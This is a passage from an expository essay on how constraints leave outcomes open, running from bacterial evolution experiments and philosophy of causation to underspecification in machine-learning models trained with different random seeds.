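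Ten of the populations came from Lenski's long-term experiment, and their ancestor already had a nearly optimal yield. After 50,000 generations they grew 45 per cent faster on average, but used glucose slightly less efficiently than their ancestor, and their internal fluxes had moved away from the calculated ones. Seven other populations had evolved on lactate, starting from about 80 per cent of the optimal yield. Their efficiency rose by 8 per cent, and their fluxes moved closer to the calculated ones. Overall, all nine populations that began at about 90 per cent or less of the optimal yield improved, while 13 of the 14 that began at 95 per cent or more declined. The calculated optimum is thus a good guide to the evolution of poorly adapted bacteria, but it describes the current state of well-adapted bacteria better than it predicts their evolution.

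Some species don't fit the calculation even roughly. *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation* (Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues, 2009) explains that earlier attempts to predict the fluxes of *L. plantarum* failed because the bacterium turns glucose into lactic acid, although a mixture of acids would give a higher yield.

Bacteria can also reach similar growth rates in different ways. *Laboratory evolution reveals a two-dimensional rate-yield tradeoff in microbial metabolism* describes eight independent experiments in which *E. coli* evolved on glucose. The growth rate rose from 0.7 per hour to between 0.95 and 1.10, but the evolved strains released acetate, a waste product that still contains usable energy, at rates ranging from 3.9 to 11.4 millimoles per hour for each gram of dry cells. Two strains whose growth rates differed by 3 per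 cent had yields that differed by 30 per cent. The earlier model, which held the food supply fixed, left almost no freedom in what a cell releases, but real bacteria can take up more glucose and waste more of it. The mutations behind such gains can also differ, as they did in Lenski's populations. *Whole-genome resequencing of Escherichia coli K-12 MG1655 undergoing short-term laboratory evolution* (Conrad, Joyce and colleagues, 2009) reports a wide range of mutations in *E. coli* that had evolved on lactate.

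Changing what selection favours doesn't guarantee that a particular flux will change with it. In *Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli*, Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether bacteria waste less when they don't have to compete for food. They grew millions of separate cultures in droplets, each starting from a single cell, so that no cell could gain by eating faster than its neighbours. To their surprise, acetate production didn't change.

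### What repeated runs can show

All three of Ibarra's glycerol cultures came close to the calculated optimum, but three runs are too few to rule out frequent exceptions. If each run independently has the same probability p of deviating from the usual result, the probability of seeing no deviation in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, or p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one deviation would exceed 95 per cent.

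| Runs, all without a deviation | 95% upper bound on the rate of deviations | Chance of seeing none if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | under 0.001% |

For more than about 30 runs, the upper bound is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. Ten identical results are compatible with one exception in every four runs, and 50 are compatible with one in 18. Ibarra and colleagues have better evidence than the bound of 63 per cent suggests, because their cultures matched a value calculated in advance as well as each other. But their experiment can't show that exceptions are rare. None of the 12 early populations in the first citrate replay evolved the ability to use citrate, but this is compatible with any success rate up to 22 per cent.

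If two runs really took place under the same stated conditions and ended differently, those conditions don't determine the outcome. No number of identical results can prove that they do, although enough of them can show that exceptions are too rare to matter for a particular purpose.

The formula fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose a biologist starts 50 cultures from a tube that happens to contain a rare mutant, and the mutant takes over all of them. Her 50 identical results provide little more evidence than a single result would about what the food and temperature determine.

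An experimenter also has to decide what to vary. Pressing one steel ruler 50 times, for example, tests only that ruler and the way someone presses it. Testing whether the load determines the direction in which a ruler bends takes 50 different rulers.

Repeating a calculation can be just as misleading. A program that finds the highest output of the imaginary cell might report that A carries 8 and B carries 2. If it follows the same steps each time, it will give that answer on every run, although A could carry as little as 4. The runs agree because the program always chooses among equally good solutions in the same way. Researchers who retrain a machine-learning model on the same data need to change the random seed for the same reason.

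How widely one varies the quantities involved also matters. Green and Jones (2016), in *Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation*, describe a study by Eldar and colleagues of a protein that helps to organise the fruit fly embryo. Its levels hardly change when the embryo has half the usual dose of one of the genes involved. To find out what could explain this, the researchers simulated more than 66,000 versions of the network of proteins, varying nine quantities by factors of up to 10,000. They rejected every version in which halving a gene's dose changed the protein's level by more than 10 per cent. Only 198 versions, about 0.3 per cent, passed.

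That percentage depends on the factor of 10,000, since a different range might have included more or fewer networks that pass. A more useful result was that in all 198 networks that passed, the concentration of the protein changed sharply from one part of the embryo to another. This suggested that another molecule carries the protein to where it accumulates, which later experiments confirmed. The requirement left the exact values of the nine quantities open but pointed to a particular mechanism.

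### Environmental determinism and possibilism

The imaginary cell shows two opposite mistakes about constraints. One is to treat a limit as the outcome, for example by concluding that A carries 8 units because it can't carry more. The other is to conclude that anything can happen because the outcome is open. Either route can carry most of the sugar, but at the highest output both must carry some.

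Geographers spent much of the early twentieth century arguing about how far the environment determines the way societies develop. Environmental determinists held that climate and terrain largely determine it. The American geographer Ellsworth Huntington, for example, argued in *Civilization and Climate* (1915) that some climates make people more energetic than others and that this accounts for much of the difference between civilisations. The French geographer Paul Vidal de la Blache emphasised instead that people can use the same environment in many ways. The historian Lucien Febvre, who defended this view in the 1920s, called it possibilism. Possibilists accept that the environment sets limits, but hold that within them a society's way of life depends on its own history, skills and choices.

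The plateau of northern Arizona has too little rain for many crops. The Hopi there have traditionally relied on growing maize, while their Navajo neighbours came to rely much more on herding sheep, which the Spanish had brought to the region. This one pair is enough to show that climate alone doesn't determine a society's livelihood. Climate still matters, since neither group could have lived by growing rice in flooded fields.

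A claim about a limit can be correct even if determinism is false. In the 1920s, when some Australians hoped their country would reach a population of 100 million or more, the geographer Griffith Taylor argued that drought would keep most of the interior almost empty. The interior is still almost empty. Taylor considered himself a determinist, but his forecast depended only on the weaker claim that dry land can't support dense farming settlements. That claim leaves mostly open how Australians would live on the coast.

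Technology can loosen a constraint without removing it. Dubai has very little fresh water, yet millions of people live there because desalination plants turn seawater into drinking water. A modern plant uses about three to four kilowatt-hours of electricity for each cubic metre of water, which is affordable for drinking and washing. But a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres to grow. Desalinating that much water would use about as much electricity as a typical European household does in a year, so wheat still isn't a sensible crop in Dubai's climate.

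To measure how much climate leaves open, one could compare many societies in similar climates, treating each as a separate run. But societies copy one another. The British scientist Francis Galton raised this objection in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. If neighbouring peoples share a custom because one learned it from the other, they don't provide two independent pieces of evidence. A hundred societies that farm in the same way in the same climate might owe their methods to a few inventions that spread. They would then count as only a few independent runs, for which the upper bound is much higher than for a hundred.

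## Are constraints causes, and what do they explain?

Griffith Taylor was right that drought would keep most of Australia's interior almost empty. Philosophers disagree about whether a limit like this drought causes the outcome or only makes the alternatives impossible.

Suppose a child releases a toy boat in a winding river, a kilometre upstream of a bridge with two arches. If nothing snags the boat, the banks and the current determine that it passes under the bridge, but they leave open which arch it goes through. That depends on eddies, gusts of wind and exactly where the child let go.

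### Voice, vocabulary and grammar

Nobody can work out the shape of a river's banks from the laws of fluid motion, because the same laws hold in every river. Michael Polanyi thought that physics and chemistry can't explain life for a similar reason.

In *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi (1968) describes a machine as being under dual control. Physical laws govern its materials, while the principles of its design govern the boundary conditions that those laws leave open. A working watch and a smashed one obey the same laws of mechanics but differ in these boundary conditions, which are the shape and arrangement of the parts. In the working watch, the watchmaker chose them. Polanyi thinks an organism is also under dual control, since its organs channel chemical processes in ways that keep it alive.

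He extends the idea to a series of levels, using the example of a spoken composition. The lowest level is the voice, which can produce sounds in a huge number of combinations. A vocabulary picks out the combinations that are words but leaves open how to combine the words. Grammar restricts them to sentences but still allows many different ones. The speaker's style narrows the choice, and the ideas in the text narrow it further. Each level relies on the one below, but nobody could derive a vocabulary from the study of sounds, grammar from a dictionary, or the content of a text from a good style.

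Polanyi's main biological example is DNA. Each position holds one of four bases, which carries two bits of information if all four are equally likely. He assumes that the chemical bonds allow any order of bases about equally well, just as the chemistry of ink allows any order of letters on a page. If the bonds forced the bases into one order, the sequence could carry no information. This happens in a crystal, where the atoms settle into the arrangement with the least energy.

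Polanyi says explicitly that boundary conditions arising in geology and geography don't create dual control, so the river isn't a case of it. He compares these conditions to a test tube, which matters to a chemist only because of the reaction inside, whereas in a machine we are interested in the boundaries themselves.

But suppose a miller digs a channel with the same shape as the river, to turn a wheel further down. A toy boat would move through both in the same way, and the laws of fluid motion don't fix the shape of either. The channel differs from the river in having a purpose. If that is why only the channel is under dual control, then machines and organisms aren't set apart from the rest of nature by the fact that the laws don't fix their shape.

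The philosopher Ernest Nagel had already raised a more general objection at a symposium in 1967, which Holton, Polanyi and colleagues published as *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* Nagel pointed out that even in physics, laws don't explain anything without initial and boundary conditions. Polanyi replied that one can't derive an integration constant, such as A or B in the equation for the mass on a spring, from the differential equation. Nagel agreed, but said that if explaining something required deriving such constants from the laws, nobody could explain even a purely physical system. Calculating the boat's path, for example, requires the position of the banks, but physics can still explain the path.

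Polanyi then accepted that irreducible boundary conditions also occur in lifeless nature. He said living things differ by containing vastly more information per cubic centimetre. This is only a difference of degree, whereas in his 1968 article he had drawn a sharp line between the two.

Ralph Burhoe, who edited the journal that published the symposium, thought that the disagreement about cells was mostly about words. If "physics and chemistry" means only the laws, Polanyi is right that the laws don't explain a cell. But physicists and chemists use boundary conditions all the time. In *Commentary on J. Bronowski's "New Concepts in the Evolution of Complexity"*, Burhoe gives the example of Niagara Falls. One can explain the falls by gravity, taking the riverbed and the cliff as given, and then explain the cliff by applying physical laws to an earlier landscape over thousands of years.

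The same applies to DNA. The biologist Barry Commoner agreed with Polanyi at the symposium that life goes beyond chemistry, but he rejected this argument for that view. He thought molecular biologists had soundly explained how forces from one DNA molecule could produce the order of bases in another. Even if the bonds within a molecule leave its sequence open, the copying process that made the molecule fixes that sequence. Polanyi was right that laws and materials don't fix an organism's structure, but they don't fix a river's course either. In both cases, the rest of the explanation lies in the system's history.

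### The bridges of Königsberg

Marc Lange thinks some explanations don't depend on history. In *Explanations by Constraint* (2023), he uses "constraint" for a principle that limits what kinds of causes there could have been. He distinguishes this from the sense in mechanics, in which a wire constrains a bead, so riverbanks aren't constraints in his sense.

Lange's main example is the conservation of energy. Suppose someone asks why an isolated system has the same energy today as it had yesterday. If conservation is a constraint, Lange argues, each force in the system conserves energy because any force would have to. Energy would still have been conserved if there had been an additional kind of force. On this view, conservation has a stronger kind of necessity than the laws that describe particular forces, and it explains the result without describing any causes. An answer that only listed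 the forces and showed that each conserves energy would be misleading, because it would make their agreement look like a coincidence.

Lange defines these degrees of necessity by asking which truths would still hold if the facts were different. He calls a set of truths stable if all of them would still have held under any supposition logically consistent with the whole set. The laws of nature together form a stable set, but facts about where cats happen to be do not. Even if Lange can't walk round his block today without passing a cat, he could have done so if a loud noise had scared the cats away. The conservation laws may form a smaller stable set, which would have held even if the laws of particular forces had been different. The truths of mathematics may form an even smaller one.

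No experiment can show what would have happened under other laws of force, so the evidence that conservation has this status comes mostly from how physicists reason. Around 1930, energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an undetected particle was carrying it away, and experimenters found the particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Pauli had treated conservation as a limit on any process, known or unknown. But Niels Bohr had been willing to give it up for this kind of decay, so not all physicists considered it beyond question.

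The bridges of Königsberg are a clear example of a mathematical constraint. In the eighteenth century, the city had seven bridges connecting two islands and the two banks of a river. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. Each time a walker passes through an area of land, she uses two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. An area with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where the walk starts or ends, so the walk is possible only if there are at most two such areas. In Königsberg, all four areas had an odd number of bridges, with five on one island and three on each of the others.

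A complete record of every failed attempt would give the causes of each wrong turn, but everyone's failure would still look like bad luck. Euler's proof shows that no walker could have succeeded, whatever route she chose and why. It also shows that adding one bridge between any two of the areas would make the walk possible, because only two areas would then have an odd number of bridges.

The toy boat is a similar example. As long as it moves continuously and stays on the river, it can't get from above the bridge to below it without passing under it. This is a mathematical fact that holds whatever forces push the boat. But the banks, not mathematics, keep the boat on the river, and in a flood it might float across a field and around the bridge. In the same way, Euler's proof explains why the walk was impossible with those seven bridges, but not why the people of Königsberg had built them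 there.

Lange also finds a constraint in how languages name relatives. English has two words for grandparents, while Swedish has four, one for each. More terms convey more information but make a language harder to learn. Siblings, parents, parents' siblings and cousins alone could be grouped in over 10 billion ways. The linguists Charles Kemp and Terry Regier found in 2012 that the overwhelming majority of the several hundred languages they studied come close to the best possible combination of simplicity and informativeness. They explained this causally, by languages' tendency to become more efficient. Lange points out that the same causes don't explain why no possible system could be both simpler and more informative than the best ones, a limit that would exist even if no language had ever come near it.

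### Causes that guide and causes that trigger

The philosopher Lauren Ross accepts that Lange's account captures something important about the bridges, but she argues in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* that many of the constraints biologists and social scientists study are causes. She uses a test from the philosopher James Woodward: one thing is a cause of another if changing the first would change the second in at least some circumstances. If someone dug a new channel for the river, the boat would end up somewhere else, so the banks pass the test. They also push on the boat when it bumps into them, as the wire pushes on the bead.

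Ross gives four marks that distinguish a causal constraint from other causes:

- It limits which outcomes are possible.
- It is external to the process it limits.
- It is relatively fixed compared with other factors.
- It guides the outcome and does not trigger it.

The riverbanks have all four features. They keep the boat out of the fields, they aren't part of its motion, they hardly change during the trip, and they don't start the trip, which the child's hand does. Ross takes this contrast between starting a process and shaping it from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who imagined a switch wired to either a bell or a lamp. Pressing the switch controls whether and when something happens, while the wiring controls whether the bell rings or the lamp lights.

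One of her medical examples has the same structure. A large blood clot that breaks loose from a vein in the leg typically lodges in the lungs rather than the brain or liver. The leg veins lead back to the heart, which pumps the blood to the lungs, where the vessels become too narrow for the clot. The clot explains why there is a blockage, but we need the layout of the vessels to explain why it is in the lungs.

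Ross says that this layout makes it impossible for the clot to do damage anywhere else. That is slightly too strong, because about a quarter of adults have a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart, and a clot occasionally passes through it and causes a stroke. The exception still supports her main claim, because a difference in the layout changes where the clot can go, as one would expect if the layout is a cause. But the impossibility is much weaker than in Königsberg, since it depends on anatomy that varies from person to person.

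Some of Ross's constraints only make an outcome less likely. People with low incomes more often live far from shops that sell fresh food, and may lack the time or money to travel to them. Ross says this can make a healthy diet extremely difficult, if not impossible. For most people it would be a soft constraint, and how much it explains depends on how much diets would change if better food were nearby and affordable.

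Elsewhere, Ross separates constraints into three kinds, which differ in whether anyone could change them and in how we know what a change would do.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Could someone change it? | How we know what a change would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-based | The laws of diffusion, which limit the width of a capillary | No | Observation and experiment |
| Mathematical | The arrangement of Königsberg's bridges | Yes | Proof |
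| Causal | The banks of a river | Yes | Observation and experiment |

Her two requirements for a causal explanation are that someone could in principle change the constraint and that the effect of the change is an empirical question. Only the causal kind meets both. Many explanations combine several kinds. For example, an ant the size of an elephant would collapse because weight grows with the cube of an animal's length, while the cross-section of its legs grows only with the square. This scaling is mathematical, but the explanation also depends on gravity and the strength of the legs. Whales can grow larger than any land animal because water supports their weight.

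The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem calls any general constraint on change causal, including the conservation of energy, according to Farr (2021) in *Review of Causation in Science, by Yemima Ben-Menahem*. She excludes only purely mathematical constraints, which have nothing to do with time. Ben-Menahem regards her difference with Lange as partly about terminology. Farr finds her criterion hard to apply in some cases. In a universe that allowed time travel, for instance, a traveller could not kill her younger self, because the resulting history would contradict itself. This limits what can change over time, yet philosophers often cite it as a non-causal explanation.

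Much of the dispute therefore concerns how widely to use the word "cause". Lange never claimed that riverbanks are non-causal, since he uses "constraint" for something else, and Ross agrees with him about the bridges. They disagree more about whether explanations by constraint are ever causal. Ross seems right about ordinary scientific usage, since biologists call blood vessels constraints on blood flow, and a surgeon who reroutes a vessel changes where the blood goes.

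### Causes that don't determine their effects

Neither the banks nor the child's letting go of the boat in midstream determines which arch it goes through. If a cause had to make its effect inevitable, neither could be a cause of the boat's passing under the left arch. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe rejected this requirement in *Causality and Determination*, her inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1971. She argued that an effect is something that comes from its cause, whether or not the cause made it necessary.

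In one of Anscombe's examples, a doctor may know that a patient caught a disease from a particular person without knowing whether everyone in the same circumstances would have caught it. Most people who believe in universal determinism would reply that there must be some further difference, perhaps in the patient's immune system, which together with the contact made the infection inevitable. Anscombe answers that there may or may not be such a difference, and that the doctor's knowledge of where the disease came from doesn't depend on it.

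She also describes a bomb connected to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material, so that the bomb explodes if the counter reaches a certain reading. If radioactive decay is undetermined, nothing determines in advance whether the bomb will explode. But if it does, whoever connected it to the counter caused the explosion and could hardly escape blame by pointing out that it might not have happened.

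One state of the world can also determine another without causing it. Determinism in Chen's sense works backwards as well as forwards. If it holds, the complete state of the world when the boat reaches the bridge, together with the laws, determines that the boat was upstream a minute before, even though reaching the bridge did not cause it to be there.

The banks can thus have a causal role in the boat's reaching the left arch even though they leave open which arch it reaches. If the child had released the boat in another river, it wouldn't have reached either arch.

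### Eroding riverbanks

Ross requires a constraint to be relatively fixed, but nothing stays fixed forever. In 2015, Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio proposed a definition of constraints relative to a timescale. Something is a constraint on a process at a given timescale if it affects the process while its own relevant features stay the same throughout that time. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and is unaltered when the reaction is over.

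Suppose the river wears away the outside of a bend by one metre a year. During the boat's 17-minute trip, the bank retreats by about three hundredths of a millimetre, so it is a constraint on the boat. Over a century, it retreats by 100 metres, ten times the width of the river. The water removes soil from the outside of the bend, where it flows fastest, and drops sand and gravel on the inside, where it flows more slowly. The bend therefore keeps growing until the river cuts through the narrow neck of land and no longer flows around the bend. On this timescale, the shape of the banks is part of the process to be explained.

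Other things still constrain the process, such as the slope of the valley and the hard rock at its sides, though the river wears these down too over millions of years. But in a severe flood, a bank may collapse within minutes, and then it isn't a constraint even on the boat's short trip. Whether the bank counts as a constraint therefore depends on how fast it changes compared with the process. That isn't a matter of opinion, because anyone can measure how far the bank moves in 17 minutes or in a century.

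Montévil and Mossio use the definition to describe what is special about organisms. Over a minute, a blood vessel guides the flow of blood without changing noticeably. Over months and years, its cells wear out and the body replaces them, which requires oxygen carried by the blood. The heart keeps the blood moving, and its cells depend on blood from the vessels. Each of these constraints helps maintain others and depends on others for its own maintenance. Montévil and Mossio call this closure of constraints.

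The parts of a watch don't maintain one another. Its gears don't repair its spring, so someone has to do that. A river helps form its own banks, but the water doesn't stay the same while it shapes them, so the water is the process that the banks constrain rather than a second constraint.

This is an answer to Polanyi. An organism's boundary conditions need no separate higher principle to maintain them, because other boundary conditions in the same organism maintain them. Every organism alive today began with a working set from its parents, but this answer doesn't explain how the first such set arose.

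### Constraints that make things possible

Juarrero, in *Downward Causation*, thinks that Polanyi overlooked this possibility because he assumed that boundary conditions must come from outside. They do in a heated layer of liquid, where someone chooses the pan and turns on the stove. But some chemical reactions produce substances that speed up their own production. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, such a feedback loop makes the colour alternate between red and blue. Juarrero holds that in these cases the loop itself creates the conditions under which the pattern forms. She may be overstating the contrast with the heated liquid, since a chemist still has to mix the ingredients, and the pattern fades when they run out.

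Juarrero also argues that constraints can enable as well as restrict, and she uses language as a comparison. In English, some letters are common and others rare, whatever their neighbours are. But letters also depend on one another. Only about 7 per cent of the letters in English text are n's, yet after the sequence "tio" the next letter is usually an n. She calls this second type of constraint context-sensitive. It makes most strings of letters very unlikely, but without such regularities there would be no words with which to say anything.

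The riverbanks also enable a toy boat's trip, by confining the water so that it is deep enough for the boat. The river carries ten cubic metres of water per second. If the same flow spread over a plain one kilometre wide, with the same slope, it would be only about six centimetres deep, and a toy boat with a ten-centimetre keel would run aground.

This is consistent with the idea that a constraint removes possibilities, because the banks reduce the possibilities for the water while increasing those for the boat. They prevent the water from spreading out in countless ways. A channel one metre deep was always one possible arrangement of the water, but without banks it would collapse at once. Juarrero makes a stronger claim, that enabling constraints expand the space of possibilities itself and create something radically new. The example doesn't require this, because a list of every possible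 arrangement of water and boats would already include the boat's trip, and the banks only make it far more probable.

Juarrero also argues that a whole can act on its parts. Suppose that the substances A, B and C form a loop in which each helps to produce the next. If the loop works better with a new substance, D, then D may replace C. Juarrero describes this as the whole selecting its parts according to how well they serve it. The loop is a cause by Ross's test, since D would have no advantage without it. Juarrero accepts that every step is still a reaction between molecules. In her view the higher level is what the molecules do under a new set of constraints, rather than something separate from them, so it needs no additional force or energy.

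### Do laws constrain too?

Polanyi holds that the laws of physics leave the boundary conditions open, and that those conditions are the constraints. Adlam, like Chen and Goldstein, regards the laws themselves as constraints. Tim Maudlin and some other philosophers think that laws produce each state of the world from earlier ones. On that view, the laws and the state of the river when the child lets go of the boat together produce the state a moment later, and so on until the boat reaches the bridge. On the constraint view, the laws exclude certain complete histories of the world, and the boat's trip is part of a history they permit.

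According to Meacham (2025), in *Constraint Accounts of Laws*, this view's main advantage is that it fits a wider range of laws that physicists take seriously. Some have proposed a law about the initial state of the universe, which no earlier state could have produced. Conservation of electric charge concerns the total charge in the world, not the behaviour of a particular object. The solutions of Einstein's equation for gravity are entire spacetimes, and some contain paths that loop back into their own past, so no moment on the loop is simply earlier than the others. A law that only has to rule out histories can take any of these forms.

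The main objection comes from the philosopher Walter Ott, who asks what "constraining" means. If it is a kind of causation, it is unclear how a law could cause anything, and the boat's motion would have a redundant cause, because the current already accounts for it. If it is something weaker, the view may not differ from the one held by followers of David Hume, that laws merely summarise the regularities in what happens. Hume's followers can also say that the world must fit its laws, in the sense that an accurate summary must fit what it summarises.

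Meacham, who defends a constraint account, accepts that constraining isn't causation but denies that this leaves laws as mere summaries of events. He imagines two worlds with exactly the same events, including a single coin toss. The chance of heads is 0.5 in one world and 0.6 in the other. On a constraint account these worlds have different laws, but on a Humean account they can't, because laws only summarise events and the events are the same.

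The example shows that the two views differ, but a Humean may doubt that there is any real difference between the two worlds, since nothing that happens in either would let its inhabitants work out which one they live in. Meacham also acknowledges that nobody who defends a constraint account has defined constraining in more basic terms. He suggests that one might say particular events conform to a law because it is a law, in a non-causal sense of "because".

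Humeans have their own difficulty with explanation. Physicists cite the law of gravity to explain why rivers run downhill. But if the law only summarises what rivers, planets and everything else do, then the behaviour of rivers is part of what makes it a law, and it is hard to see how the law could also explain that behaviour. Humeans usually answer that the events explain why the summary is true, while the summary explains each event in a different sense, by showing how it fits a wider pattern. Defenders of the constraint view think an explanation should do more than this, but they have not yet said how a law limits what happens.

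## What do the training data and objective leave open in a learned system?

Training data limit a model by ruling out parameter values that fit the data badly. Many other values usually fit about equally well, and these can give very different predictions about anything the data don't cover.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The parameter β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. The numbers change as follows:

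dS/dt = −βIS/N, dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D, dR/dt = I/D.

Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. The number of infected people then grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. If the rate is 0.1 a day, infections double about every seven days. This growth could come from a disease that spreads slowly from people who stay infectious for 20 days or one that spreads fast from people who are infectious for one day.

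The two epidemics end very differently. Infections stop growing when βS/N = 1/D, which means that the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R<sub>0</sub>. Here R<sub>0</sub> = βD is the number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(R<sub>0</sub>S). Integrating this from the start, when S is almost N and I is almost zero, gives I/N = 1 − S/N + (1/R<sub>0</sub>) ln(S/N). At the peak, S/N is 1/R<sub>0</sub>, so

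largest share infected at once = 1 − (1 + ln R<sub>0</sub>)/R<sub>0</sub>.

| β (per day) | D (days) | R<sub>0</sub> | Early growth (per day) | Largest share infected at once | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 | 3 | 0.1 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 15% | 80% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4% | 18% |

In a city of a million people, the same early counts are therefore compatible with a peak of either about 300,000 or about 4,000 infected people.

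D'Amour and colleagues used gradient descent to fit β and D to simulated early counts. It always found a pair that fitted, but which pair it found depended on the starting value of D. When they drew the starting values from a different probability distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed too. The data constrained only β − 1/D, so the arbitrary choice of starting distribution determined how likely each fitting pair was to be found.

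Later data would narrow the forecasts. Once 1 per cent of the population has caught the disease, growth slows to 0.0985 a day in the first epidemic and 0.089 in the third. Real case counts are usually too noisy to show such a difference quickly, so epidemiologists look for other evidence. If studies of patients show that people stay infectious for ten days, for example, β has to be 0.2.

### When different parameters matter

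Training data can determine a model's behaviour without determining its parameters. Suppose a model predicts y = abx, and in the data y is always 6x. The data fix only the product ab, so a = 2 and b = 3 fit as well as a = 1 and b = 6, and both pairs give the same prediction for every x. Similarly, the units in a typical neural network layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the output, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements.

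Suppose the model is y = ax<sub>1</sub> + bx<sub>2</sub>, and x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are equal in every training example. The data fix only the sum a + b. If the sum is 6, a model with a = 6 and b = 0 makes the same predictions as one with a = 0 and b = 6 on all the training data and on any held-out data from the same source. But for an input with x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, the first predicts 6 and the second predicts 0.

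*Predicting is not Understanding* gives the more realistic example of a collection of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A model can label nearly all of them correctly by recognising either the object or the background, but only a model that recognises the object will correctly label a bird in a street. Nothing in the photographs shows that the labels refer to objects. For other tasks, such as outlining regions in medical scans, it can make sense to prioritise texture over shape.

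D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The expected error of a model f is E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y is the correct output and ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. Many models may come close to the lowest possible expected error. Held-out data can't help a developer choose among these models because they all score about the same, and more data from the same source would only measure those scores more precisely.

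Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the data favour the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the judgment of doctors, who may have known things the photograph didn't show. A model that ignored the ink would have scored lower, so one would expect every well-trained model to use it. In an underspecified case, a model that ignores the misleading feature can score just as well as one that uses it.

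Retraining a model with different seeds reveals underspecification if the resulting models score alike but behave differently on other inputs. If they all behave alike, the cause may be the architecture or optimiser, which stayed the same in every run, rather than the data and objective.

### Fifty image classifiers

In a 2020 study, D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed. They then tested the models on ordinary held-out photographs, on digitally altered copies, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

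| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.11 |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |

Training almost determined the models' accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than 20 times as much. Picking the model with the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't have helped, since that accuracy was at most weakly related to performance on the altered images.

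Models differed more in their individual answers than in any of these averages. Two models that each get 75.9 per cent of the images right could disagree on none of them, or on as many as 48.2 per cent if they never made a mistake on the same image. Pairs of models actually disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images, although their average accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied.

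The researchers also tested 30 versions of a larger classifier first trained on about 300 million other images. These versions disagreed on 6 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 25 per cent of the ObjectNet images. More data and a larger model therefore reduced the disagreement considerably, but the versions' accuracy still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.09 on ordinary photographs.

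### Genetic scores and provable robustness

The equation with x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> has a close counterpart in medical genetics. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so if one variant affects a trait, many others nearby predict it almost as well. Researchers who build a genetic score usually group such variants into clusters and include one representative from each. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives.

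All 1,000 scores did about equally well on other British volunteers. The scores differed much more in how well they did on volunteers whom the study classed as non-British, probably in part because variants that occur together in one population don't always do so in another. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the scores came in the same order in both groups and 0 that the orders were unrelated. A standard method for choosing the representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British volunteers, but no better on the others.

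Neural networks can also differ in how well they withstand small changes to their inputs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. For each of 100 images, they then used a program to try to prove that no change to the pixels, up to a certain size, could alter the network's answer. This succeeded for 54 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points.

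That figure probably makes the networks seem more different than they are. The average falls from 82 per cent to 22 per cent when the permitted change grows from 0.006 to 0.008, so near the middle of this range, a network that tolerates changes about 0.001 larger than another's would score roughly 30 points higher. The program also stopped looking for a proof after five minutes, and failing to find one in that time doesn't show that a harmful change exists. Still, accuracy barely predicted which networks would do well. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

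### Language models trained more than once

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so few researchers have done it many times under the same conditions. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of English documents, but changing the random seed changed the starting parameters and how the documents were grouped during training.

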